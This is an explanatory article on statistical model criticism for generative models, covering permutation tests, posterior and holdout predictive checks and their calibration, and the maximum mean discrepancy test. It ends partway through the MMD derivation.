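# Model criticism: finding where a generative model's samples differ from held-out data

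## What model criticism asks and how a statistical test answers

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data, from which a computer can draw new data points. Image generators and large language models are familiar examples, and physicists use smaller ones as fast substitutes for slow simulations of particle detectors. Eguchi (2026), in *Statistical Inference via Generative Models*, describes a common construction in which the model draws a vector of random noise Z from a simple distribution and passes it through a fitted function G to produce a new data point X = G(Z). For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, X is a list of 784 numbers. Language models instead draw one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it.

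Model criticism is the search for ways a fitted model misrepresents the data. Many of its methods compare samples from the model with held-out data, meaning real data not used to fit the model. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, list limited flexibility, too little training data, imperfect optimisation and limited numerical precision as sources of error. A model built from smooth transformations tends to blur sharp edges and leave some probability in the empty space between separate clusters. A generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a classifier, may produce only one of several kinds of data point. The critic usually does not know in advance which of these errors to look for.

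### Why the usual ways of judging a model do not show where it fails

The standard score is the average log-likelihood of held-out data, which is the mean of the log probability (or log density) that the model assigns to each real point. For text, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

A model's log-likelihood can stay high while nearly all its samples are bad, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Suppose a mixture draws from a good image model p 1% of the time and from a model q that produces only noise the other 99%. Its density at an image x is 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x), which is at least 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm), below p's. This gap is small for the 32-by-32 images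 of the CIFAR-10 data set, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood on new images.

Held-out likelihood evaluates the model only at real points. *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) recommends looking for a pattern among the points that received low probability, which may well reveal data that the model neglects. This search will not find the noise images in the mixture, because no real point lies near them. For many models, moreover, nobody can compute the likelihood.

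In that case researchers often score the samples. One such score for text is generative perplexity, the perplexity that a second, fixed language model assigns to the samples. Papers usually report it with token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within a sample. *SOL* (2026), a paper on measuring gaps between text distributions, points out that neither number uses the data distribution. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes an extreme case, a sampler that needs no training and emits the same sequence on every draw. On OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, it reaches a generative perplexity of 19.6, which rivals the best diffusion language models (models that produce text by gradually removing noise). Its token entropy of 5.93 also looks normal, because entropy is computed within each sequence and repeating that sequence across draws doesn't lower it. Scores that use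 real data avoid this failure, but Diefenbacher and colleagues note that any single global number can miss an error confined to a small region.

The remaining option is to have people look at the samples. People are good at spotting a bad sample but much worse at noticing what never appears. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, observed that human evaluation does not catch a model that plagiarises its training set. Asking people directly about variety does not fully solve this. In the experiments in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. For images, Theis and colleagues argued that a person can look at only a tiny fraction of the possible images,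 so a model that covers a small part of them can pass inspection.

Wrong proportions are harder still to see, since every sample may be fine. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked language models for coat colours in equal proportions and for heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Llama-3.3 made 96% of the coats green, and every model's heights had a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire. They favoured "up", but when the prompt listed the same words in a different order, they favoured "left" and "right". In both experiments the prompt stated the correct proportions, so the error was easy to measure. Nobody can write down the correct proportions for photographs or essays, so held-out data have to stand in for them.

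### Box's cycle, and why criticism is not a contest between models

The statistician George Box established criticism as a part of modelling. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) describes scientific learning as an iteration between criticism and estimation, where estimation means fitting the model's unknown quantities. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box writes estimation as M + y, the model combined with the data, and criticism as M − y, the model minus the data. The investigator then looks for a pattern in what remains after the subtraction.

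*Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) describes an investigator who acts as both the model's sponsor and its critic. If the critic finds that some aspect of the data disagrees with the model, the investigator either changes the model or collects more data on that aspect. The fitted parameters are worth interpreting only after criticism has failed to discredit the model. Blei revived the idea for machine learning as "Box's loop", in which the investigator builds a model, fits it, criticises it and revises it, repeating these steps until the model is good enough to use.

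Choosing among models can miss a flaw they all share. For example, a team might pick the text generator with the lowest perplexity out of three without learning that all three write far too few questions. Criticism, by contrast, doesn't require a second model. Blei argues that a team with time to build only one model still gains from knowing where it succeeds and fails. He adds that fitting a complex model usually involves approximations, so the critic should test the model and the fitting algorithm together, as people will use them.

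Box warned that people can see a pattern in almost any set of data, so he wanted those criticizing a model to check the patterns they see with significance tests. Such a test measures how often a pattern at least as strong as the one observed would appear by chance.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose a critic suspects that a text model gets sentence length wrong. She draws four sentences from the model and picks four held-out sentences at random, each from a different document, and counts the words. (The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.)

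- Model: 11, 12, 13, 15, with a mean of 12.75
- Held-out data: 14, 16, 17, 18, with a mean of 16.25

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that model sentences and real sentences have the same distribution of lengths. The test statistic is a number computed from the data whose extreme values are evidence against the null hypothesis. She uses the absolute difference in mean length, |12.75 − 16.25| = 3.5, because the model's sentences could be too short or too long on average.

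Is 3.5 large? If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "model" and "data" carry no information about length. Any four of the eight sentences could equally well have carried the label "model". There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four from eight, and the critic can work out the difference in means for every one of them:

| Size of the difference in means | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
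|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of relabellings | 8 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the 70 relabellings give a difference of 3.5 or more. Their "model" groups are {11, 12, 13, 15} (the one she observed), {11, 12, 13, 14}, and the complements of these two sets. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, which here is 4/70, or about 0.057. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

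The critic fixes a level in advance, the rate of false rejections she will tolerate, and rejects if the p-value is no higher than that level. At the usual 5% she does not reject, because 0.057 is above 0.05. With groups this small, she could have rejected only if all four sentences in one group were longer than all four in the other, which has a p-value of 2/70, about 0.029.

Failing to reject is weak evidence here because the test has low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting when the two distributions do differ. Suppose each real sentence is as long as the longer of two independent model sentences, which is a substantial difference. Leaving ties aside, four sentences from each side would separate completely only about 7% of the time, so the test would miss the difference about 93% of the time. With forty sentences on each side, and model lengths spread evenly over their range, the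 power rises to roughly 80%. Small samples cause the same problem when people compare models by eye. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes that researchers should often read inconclusive human comparisons of generative models as underpowered, not as evidence that the models are equally good.

Power also depends on the statistic. In the heights example, the models' spread was far too small. If a model gets the average height right and only the spread wrong, a difference in means has almost no power to detect the error, however many heights the critic collects, while a difference in standard deviations would reveal it quickly. The critic therefore has to guess the kind of error before choosing a statistic, and much of the later work on model criticism tries to remove the need for that guess.

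Relabelling works for any statistic. Diefenbacher and colleagues separate choosing a statistic from calibrating it, which means turning its value into a p-value, and they present permutation as a calibration that needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It does require the points to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is why the critic took her real sentences from different documents. With a hundred points on each side there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ relabellings, so in practice a computer tries a random sample of them, often about a thousand.

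### Three null hypotheses that are easy to confuse

"The model fits the data" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher fits a normal distribution to the heights of 500 people and obtains a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. She could then test any of these claims:

- Some normal distribution generated the 500 heights.
- The normal distribution with mean 170 and standard deviation 10 could have generated the 500 heights.
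- The normal distribution with mean 170 and standard deviation 10 generates the heights of people not yet measured.

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani attribute much confusion about p-values to mixing up claims of this kind.

The claim that heights follow "some normal distribution" is about a whole class of models, and classical goodness-of-fit tests address claims of this kind. Such a claim is easy to refute when the class is narrow. If the heights form two well-separated humps, no choice of mean and standard deviation will make a normal distribution fit them. Lloyd and Ghahramani consider a much larger class, "some deep belief network", an early kind of layered generative network. The claim that the data came from some network in this class is very hard to falsify, because a large enough network has settings that come close to almost any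 data set, including settings that more or less store it. Even if a test doesn't reject the claim, the critic learns nothing about the one network that training produced, which is the one people will use.

Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore prefer to test whether the particular fitted model could have produced the data it was fitted to. Posterior predictive checks are the Bayesian version of this test. The test can refute a model, but it is lenient because fitting has already moved the model towards the same data. For example, a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood has exactly the mean of its training data, so a check on the mean can never fail. A model that stores its training points and samples from them at random would pass almost any such check.

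People who want to generate new images or text care most about whether the model matches future data, and testing this requires data that wasn't used to fit the model. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggest reserving some of the data for criticism alone, though this leaves less for training. The permutation test also needs held-out data because it assumes that, under the null hypothesis, model samples and real points are interchangeable, and training points are not interchangeable with samples from a model fitted to them. Held-out data reveal some kinds of copying but not all. If a model replays fifty stored sentences, comparing a few thousand samples with a few thousand held-out sentences will reveal the copying. But a model that replays a million stored images produces samples close to a fresh random selection of real images, and a test with a thousand held-out images has almost no power to detect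 the copying.

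## Predictive checks: comparing real data with data the model simulates

A predictive check compares a number computed from the real data with the same number computed from many data sets that the model simulates. Suppose a model of daily rainfall simulates 1,000 years, none with more than 150 dry days, but the real year had 200. The model produces too few dry days, so the critic knows what to fix. She learns how much the number varies by chance by running the model many times, whereas in a permutation test she would reshuffle labels.

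### Where the simulated data come from

Statisticians developed predictive checks for Bayesian models. Such a model has a prior distribution p(θ), which describes what the investigator believes about the parameters θ before seeing the data, and a likelihood p(y | θ), which gives the distribution of the data y for each value of θ. Fitting the model produces the posterior distribution p(θ | y), proportional to p(θ)p(y | θ), which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data.

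To simulate a replicated data set ỹ, of the same size and form as the real one, the computer needs a value of θ. It can get one in several ways:

- In a prior predictive check, which Box proposed in 1980, the computer draws θ from the prior, so the check tests the prior and the likelihood together. If the prior is very vague, the simulated data sets vary so wildly that few real data sets look unusual beside them.
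- In a posterior predictive check, which Guttman proposed in 1967 and Rubin developed in 1984, the computer draws θ from the posterior. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe ỹ as the data that would appear if someone repeated the experiment tomorrow with the same unknown θ that produced today's data.
- In a plug-in check, the computer uses a single best estimate of θ for every simulated data set and ignores the uncertainty about it. Most neural generative models allow only this version, because training produces one setting of the network's weights and no posterior.

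The full procedure for a posterior predictive check has four steps, where T is the statistic that the analyst has chosen:

1. Fit the model and draw, say, 1,000 values of θ from the posterior. Bayesian software usually produces these draws anyway.
2. For each value of θ, simulate one replicated data set ỹ.
3. Compute T(y) for the real data and T(ỹ) for each replicated data set.
4. Plot the 1,000 values of T(ỹ) as a histogram and mark T(y) on it. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of replicated data sets for which T(ỹ) is at least as large as T(y).

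A p-value near 0 means that the real statistic is higher than in almost all the replicated data sets, and a p-value near 1 means that it is lower. The same replicated data sets can be used to check any number of statistics. Gelman and colleagues recommend looking at the plot whenever possible, because it also shows how large the misfit is.

They also let the statistic depend on the parameters, and call the result a discrepancy, D(y, θ). One example is the chi-squared discrepancy,

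X²(y, θ) = Σ (yᵢ − E(yᵢ | θ))² / Var(yᵢ | θ),

which measures how far the observations lie from their expected values, relative to the scatter that the model predicts. For each draw of θ, the computer evaluates both D(y, θ) and D(ỹ, θ), and the p-value is the share of draws for which the replicated value is at least as large as the real one. This measures the distance between the data and the model at plausible parameter values, where a classical test measures the distance between the data and the best-fitting curve.

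The choice among these versions can change the p-value. Gelman and colleagues checked a model of death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, which assumed that the rate rises faster and faster with age. For two of the versions, they fitted the best such curve to the real deaths and to each replicated data set, and compared the chi-squared distances. Simulating from the single best estimate gave a p-value of 16%, and simulating from the posterior gave 10%. The first p-value was higher because the best estimate lay at the edge of the shapes that the model allows, and data simulated from there fit those shapes less well than data simulated from a more typical plausible curve. The parameter-dependent discrepancy gave 6.3% and did not require fitting a new curve to every replicated data set.

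### Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light

In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light took to travel 7,442 metres. Statisticians record them as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds. Two are very low, at −44 and −2, and the other 64 lie between 16 and 40. *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a textbook by Gelman, Carlin, Stern and Rubin, uses the data to teach predictive checks. In *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) dispute part of the textbook's interpretation.

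The model treats the measurements as 66 independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is vague (uniform in μ and log σ). The sample mean is 26.2 and the sample standard deviation is 10.7.

The smallest measurement can serve as the statistic. In most replicated data sets, it falls between −10 and 10. The real minimum is −44, about 6.5 standard deviations below the mean. Fewer than one replicated data set in a million would contain a value that low, so the normal model does not fit.

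Now take the sample variance, s², as the statistic. Under this prior, the posterior distribution of σ² is that of 65s²/B, where B is a chi-squared variable with 65 degrees of freedom (the sum of the squares of 65 independent standard normal variables). Given σ², the variance of a replicated data set is σ²A/65, where A is another such variable, independent of B. Substituting one into the other gives

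replicated variance = s² × A/B.

The replicated variance exceeds the real one exactly when A exceeds B, which happens half the time because A and B have the same distribution. The p-value is therefore 0.5 for Newcomb's data, and it would be 0.5 for any other 66 numbers that are not all equal.

The variance check cannot fail because σ is fitted to match the variance. Without the two low values, the standard deviation would be only 5.1. Including them more than doubles it, so the fitted model reproduces the total spread but gets the shape wrong. Checking the minimum reveals this because a normal distribution has no parameter that changes only its lowest value. The model also fits the middle of the data poorly. Only about three quarters of its simulated measurements fall between 16 and 40, compared with 64 of Newcomb's 66. An analyst would have to think of checking that range, whereas the kernel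 method that Lloyd and Ghahramani applied to the same data searches for such regions automatically.

The textbook also checks whether the data are lopsided once the outliers are set aside. Its discrepancy compares the distance from μ to the 61st smallest measurement (36) with the distance from μ to the 6th smallest (20). The textbook reports a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and concludes that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues ran a million simulations and obtained 0.208. They object that nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing how often a correct model would produce a value that low, and for posterior predictive p-values that frequency is usually not 20.8%. They don't claim that the data are lopsided.

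### The objection about using the data twice

An ordinary p-value has a uniform distribution when the null hypothesis holds, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.3 in 30%, and so on. Statisticians call such a p-value calibrated. A posterior predictive p-value generally isn't calibrated, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Fitting pulls the replicated data towards the real data, so the p-values cluster around 0.5.

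Bayarri and Berger pressed this objection in 2000. In the same year, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showed that in large samples the p-value is uniform under a correct model if the statistic is independent of the fitted parameters, but tends to 0.5, whether or not the model is correct, if the two are perfectly correlated. Most statistics fall between these extremes. Hjort and colleagues cite a case in which Bayarri and Berger obtained a p-value of 0.409 from data that conflicted seriously with the model. Analysts also can't rely on the error always being conservative. Meng proved in 1994 that, averaged over the prior, a correct model produces a p-value of α or less at most 2α of the time, so the rate of false rejections could be as high as twice the nominal rate.

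*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which the check fails completely. The model treats y₁, …, yₙ as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², and the prior for μ is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The statistic is the sample mean ȳ. The real data come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The average of n Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so ȳ does not converge as n grows.

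The posterior distribution of μ is normal, with mean m = ρȳ + (1 − ρ)μ₀ and variance ρσ²/n, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/n). A replicated data set adds its own sampling noise, with variance σ²/n, so its mean is normal with mean m and variance (1 + ρ)σ²/n. The p-value is therefore

p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ − m) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The numerator, ȳ − m, equals (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀), and 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The denominator shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Their ratio therefore goes to zero, and p goes to 1 − Φ(0) = 0.5.

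The derivation requires only that ȳ doesn't grow with n, which is true even for Cauchy data, so the data needn't be normal. As Moran and colleagues point out, the check measures only how close the posterior mean is to the sample mean, which is a property of the model and would be much the same for almost any data.

### Recalibrating the p-value does not restore its power

One remedy is to calibrate the posterior predictive p-value. Hjort and colleagues simulate many data sets from the prior and the likelihood, run the whole posterior predictive check on each, and record the p-values. The calibrated p-value is the share of these that are at or below the p-value from the real data. It is uniformly distributed by construction when the model and prior are correct. The drawback is that the method requires running one simulation inside another. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura had earlier suggested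 a similar correction that simulates the data sets from the posterior.

Recalibration makes the value 0.208 interpretable, but it does not help detect that the Cauchy data are not normal. When n is large, each simulated mean has an even chance of exceeding the observed one, so the computed p-value is 0.5 plus simulation noise for both normal and Cauchy data. Moran and colleagues show that ranking this noise against other noise of the same kind gives a uniform p-value in both cases. Computing the p-value exactly would not help much, because the method of Hjort and colleagues would then in effect test whether ȳ is plausible under the prior, which has nothing to do with whether the data are normal.

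Bayarri and Berger proposed a different remedy, the partial posterior predictive check, which removes the information in the statistic from the posterior before simulating. This calibrates the p-value, but Moran and colleagues note that it can be difficult to compute and that the analyst has to start again for every new statistic.

### Checking against held-out data

The holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues is more direct. The analyst splits the data, fits the model to one part, and compares the replicated data with the other part. This tests the model on data not used to fit it, like the people not yet measured in the heights example.

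For the normal model, write z̄ for the mean of n held-out points. The p-value becomes

p = 1 − Φ( (z̄ − m) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ).

For large n, ρ is close to 1 and m is close to ȳ. If the data are normal, z̄ − ȳ has variance 2σ²/n, which matches the denominator, so the ratio is standard normal and p is uniform. If the data are Cauchy, z̄ − ȳ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 2 at every sample size, while the denominator shrinks as n grows. The ratio therefore grows without limit, and the probability that the check rejects tends to one. With σ = 1, a vague prior and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the power is about 91% for n = 100 and about 99% for n = 10,000.

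The mean succeeds here because averages of real data vary far more from one sample to the next than the model allows. The check doesn't detect that the data have the wrong shape.

Moran and colleagues then tried the method on ridge regression, a linear regression whose prior pulls the coefficients towards zero. They simulated 50 observations with 100 input variables and used the chi-squared discrepancy as the statistic. With more coefficients than observations, the model can fit every data point exactly unless the prior restrains it, and a larger prior variance c weakens that restraint. At small c, both the posterior predictive check and the holdout check accepted the model. At large c, the model overfitted badly and the holdout check rejected it. The posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5 at every c, and neither recalibrated version of that check rejected the model. Box's prior predictive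 check rejected it, but only at larger values of c.

The simulated data in this experiment came from a linear model with normal noise, so the likelihood was correct. But the wide prior let the model fit the noise, so it predicted new data badly. The rejection would matter to someone who plans to use the fitted model for prediction, though someone who only wants to know whether a linear model is appropriate might regard it as a distraction.

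Real text gave a similar result. Moran and colleagues fitted topic models to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. A topic model treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. For another 1,000 articles, they used half the words in each to estimate its mixture and the other half to check the model. As they raised the number of topics to 1,000, the posterior predictive p-value stayed close to 0.5. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics, where it was overfitting.

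The holdout check did not reject models with too few topics to describe a newspaper well. Moran and colleagues attribute this to overly simple models spreading their probability widely, so that their replicated data include extreme values and the real data do not stand out. Their log-likelihood statistic is therefore better at detecting overfitting than at detecting a model that is too vague. In another experiment, they fitted a linear model to data with a curved structure. The holdout check rejected the model 63.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the posterior predictive check.

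### Gelman's reply: the p-value need not be uniform

Gelman (2013) accepts the mathematics but disputes that it describes a fault. *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* considers one observation y from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, where the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. If y = 500, it is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and the recalibrated p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁷. But the prior is so wide that it barely affects the fit. The posterior for θ is centred on 499.95 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is what the analyst would want, and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486.

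Gelman considers 0.486 the right answer. Changing the prior's standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 leaves the posterior almost unchanged but greatly changes the recalibrated p-value. An analyst who cares about the fitted model's predictions doesn't benefit from a test that flags a part of the prior that doesn't affect them. Gelman reads a p-value of 0.4 as a 40% chance that tomorrow's statistic will exceed today's if the model is true. He also doesn't value power for its own sake. All his models are false, and enough data would reject any of them, so he doesn't want the test to reject a false model whose predictions fit the data.

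Gelman also gives an example that counts against his own position. An analyst plans 1,000 observations, obtains only 10, and has the model fill in the other 990. She then checks the skewness of the completed data. The check can hardly ever reject, even if the 10 real values are badly skewed, because the model supplied 99% of the data under test. Here the posterior predictive p-value is useless, but the recalibrated one works. Gelman concludes that the right choice depends on the application, and advises against discrepancies that depend heavily on unknown quantities. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, a later exchange with the epidemiologist, Gelman (2014) attributes their disagreement to different purposes. Some people want a test that rejects at a set rate, while he wants to explore how the model misfits.

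His defence is convincing for y = 500, where the fitted model predicts tomorrow's observation well, but much less so for the Cauchy data. Averaged over data sets, tomorrow's Cauchy mean has a 50% chance of exceeding today's, so a p-value of 0.5 is correct as a probability. But the normal model also predicts that tomorrow's mean will be very close to today's, and it usually won't be. The check therefore misses an error in the kind of prediction Gelman cares about.

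An analyst who follows Gelman can still catch the error by choosing a statistic that fitting did not already match, as Newcomb's minimum shows. Moran and colleagues concede that the maximum would reveal the misfit to the Cauchy data even in an ordinary posterior predictive check. Half of all samples of 100 standard Cauchy values have a maximum above about 46, while a normal model with σ = 1 would rarely produce a value more than four units from its mean. But Moran and colleagues reply that an analyst often can't tell how closely a statistic is tied to the fitted parameters. She can work this out on paper for a variance and a normal distribution, but not for a topic model with hundreds of topics, whether she or a language model proposed the statistic. Held-out data help when she picks a statistic that is too closely tied to the fit, but no data can reveal a misfit through a statistic that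 takes the same value under the model and in reality.

### What splitting the data costs

Holding out data weakens both the fit and the check, because each uses fewer points. Suppose fitting has no effect on a statistic, and a check that uses all the data has 80% power at the 5% level. With half the data, the power falls to about 51%. The posterior predictive check is already calibrated for such a statistic, so splitting the data only does harm. Splitting also makes the p-value depend on how the points happen to be divided, and it rules out statistics that need the whole data set, such as the longest dry spell in a rainfall record.

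Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same method as the current holdout check. They also showed by simulation that an earlier version from Moran's group, which fitted the model to all the data and compared it with new data, was not calibrated. Moran's group then corrected it. According to Li and Huggins's theory, the power of a split check tends to one as the data grow if the model cannot match the average value of the statistic, and levels off otherwise.

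For example, suppose the data fitted by the normal model with known σ are also normal, but their true standard deviation is r times the assumed one. The model can match the mean perfectly, so the check can detect the error only through the variability of the mean. As the sample grows, the power of a two-sided check at the 5% level tends to 2Φ(−1.96/r). If r is 2, the check rejects about a third of the time, whether there are a thousand points or a billion. If r is 1/2, it almost never rejects. The misfit to Cauchy data was easy to detect because their spread is infinite.

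To fix this, Li and Huggins propose the divided split check. The analyst divides the data into k groups, runs a split check within each, and tests whether the k p-values look uniform. If the model assumes too much spread, the p-values cluster around 0.5, which the uniformity test can detect even though no single p-value looks suspicious. The power of the check tends to one as k grows, but k has to grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the number of data points to keep false rejections at the chosen level.

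In one simulation, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance of a count equals its mean, to counts whose variance was about 200 times their mean. With the sample mean as the statistic, the posterior predictive check had power near zero, the single split check levelled off at about 0.9, and the divided check approached one. When the counts varied too little for a Poisson model, the single split check had power near zero, but the divided check still detected the error unless it was very slight. The divided check needs a lot of data because it divides the data into groups and then splits each group into points for fitting and points for checking. With 5,000 points, it uses about 65 groups of 77. For small data sets, Li and Huggins recommend the single split check, with roughly half to 70% of the data used for fitting.

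### Leaving out one point at a time

In a leave-one-out check, the analyst holds out each observation yᵢ in turn, fits the model to the other n − 1 points, and computes uᵢ, the probability that this model assigns to a value of yᵢ or lower. If the model predicts well, the uᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Holding out Newcomb's lowest measurement, −44, makes it stand out more. When the fit includes −44, the standard deviation is 10.7 and −44 lies 6.5 standard deviations below the mean. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 6.2 and −44 lies more than 11 standard deviations below the mean. To avoid fitting the model n times, software usually fits it once and reweights the posterior draws to approximate removing each point.

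The remaining difficulty is that each point is left out of its own fit but used in all the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that this makes the uᵢ depend on one another. The correlation between any two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it matters when the model is complex relative to the amount of data. The uᵢ then spread out more evenly than independent values would, so standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely and miss many bad models. In simulations with an essentially correct model, the widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run at the 5% level, rejected at most 0.2% of the time.

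Their solution gives each uᵢ its own p-value pᵢ, converts it to tan(π(0.5 − pᵢ)), and averages the results. Each converted value follows a Cauchy distribution under the null hypothesis. The Cauchy distribution's heavy tails are useful here because extreme values of such an average have nearly the same probability whether or not the terms are correlated. The best calibrated of their three tests, PIET-C, falsely rejected the model between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time. In models with many parameters and few observations, it was much better than its competitors at detecting data with heavier tails than the model assumed. When the data had lighter tails than the model, its power dropped to zero, because PIET-C gives small p-values only to observations that are extreme under the model, and light-tailed data contain too few of those.

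Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, draw one value of θ from the posterior given all the data, rather than leaving any out, and compute each uᵢ under that value. If the model and prior are correct, the drawn θ and the data have the same joint distribution as the true θ and the data, so the uᵢ are exactly uniform and independent. Because one draw may be unrepresentative, they combine the results from many draws. Combining appears to make the test somewhat less accurate. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations, tests based on a single draw falsely rejected 4.4% to 6.0% of the time, and the combined tests 6.3% to 10.7%.

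Few of these refinements carry over to large generative models. A trained image generator usually has one setting of its weights and no posterior to reweight, and photographs have no natural order that would give "this value or lower" a meaning. That leaves a plug-in check against held-out data, in which the critic generates many sets of samples, each as large as the held-out set, and sees where the held-out statistic falls among theirs. If the generator matches the data distribution, the held-out set is one more set from the same source, so the p-value is valid without correction. But the critic still has to reduce thousands of photographs to one number, and the check can find only errors that change that number.

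## Maximum mean discrepancy: a test that searches for the statistic

If a text model gets sentence lengths right but vocabulary wrong, a test of sentence length won't detect the problem. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model could test many statistics, but twenty independent tests at the 5% level would reject a perfect model about 64% of the time. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces these separate tests with a single test that covers a family of statistics. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out the method in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, and Lloyd and Ghahramani later applied it to model criticism.

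Let P be the model's distribution, Q the distribution of the data, and F a family of functions that each turn a data point into a number. Then

MMD(P, Q) = sup ( E f(x) − E f(y) ) over all f in F,

where x is a draw from P, y is a draw from Q, E means the average, and sup means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). If F contained only the function "number of words", the MMD would be the difference in mean sentence length.

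### How large the family should be

Suppose F contains every continuous function with values between −1 and 1. For any two different distributions, some function in F has different averages under the two. But with samples of 1,000 model images and 1,000 real ones, and no image in both sets, some function in F equals 1 at every model image and −1 at every real one. The difference in averages is then 2, the largest possible. It would also be 2 for two samples from the same distribution. Every relabelling in a permutation test gives 2, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never rejects.

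If the family of functions is too small, the test misses errors. *Representing and comparing probabilities* (Gretton, 2017) gives examples. The function f(x) = x separates two normal distributions with different means. If only their variances differ, x does not separate them, but x² does. A normal distribution and a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) can have the same mean and variance, in which case no polynomial of degree two can separate them.

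The family should therefore contain functions of almost any shape but restrict those that jump between neighbouring points. Kernels provide such a family.

### Kernels and the functions they define

A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

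With one argument fixed at a point c, the kernel becomes a function of the other argument, a smooth bump centred on c. The family consists of weighted sums of such bumps, f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(cᵢ, t), with any centres and any positive or negative weights, together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call it a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The size of a function, ‖f‖, comes from

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ),

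and k must be a function for which this sum is never negative. The MMD uses only functions of size 1 or less.

This limit rules out sudden jumps. With σ = 1, a function of size 1 can change by up to 1.4 between two points 3 units apart, but by no more than 0.1 between points 0.1 apart. Bumps at such close points nearly coincide, so a big change between them requires large weights of opposite sign, which make the function's size large too. The function that equalled 1 at every model image and −1 at every real one would usually be far over the limit.

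### Deriving the formula

The derivation needs an inner product, which works like the dot product of two vectors. For f = Σ aᵢ k(cᵢ, ·) and g = Σ bⱼ k(dⱼ, ·), it is ⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(cᵢ, dⱼ). If g is a single bump at x, the inner product is Σ aᵢ k(cᵢ, x), which is just f(x). Evaluating a function at x is therefore the same as taking its inner product with the bump at x. The rest takes four steps:

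1. Average the bumps under each distribution, which gives μ_P(t) = E k(x, t) and μ_Q(t) = E k(y, t). Because f(x) is the inner product of f with the bump at x, the average of f under the model is ⟨f, μ_P⟩, and its average under the data distribution is ⟨f, μ_Q⟩.
2. Subtract: E f(x) − E f(y) = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.
3. Maximise over f. Among vectors of length 1, the one with the largest dot product with a given vector points in the same direction, and the same holds here. The best function is f* = (μ_P − μ_Q) / ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and the maximum is MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.
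4. Square the result and expand it into ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩. Each of these inner products is an average of kernel values, so

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

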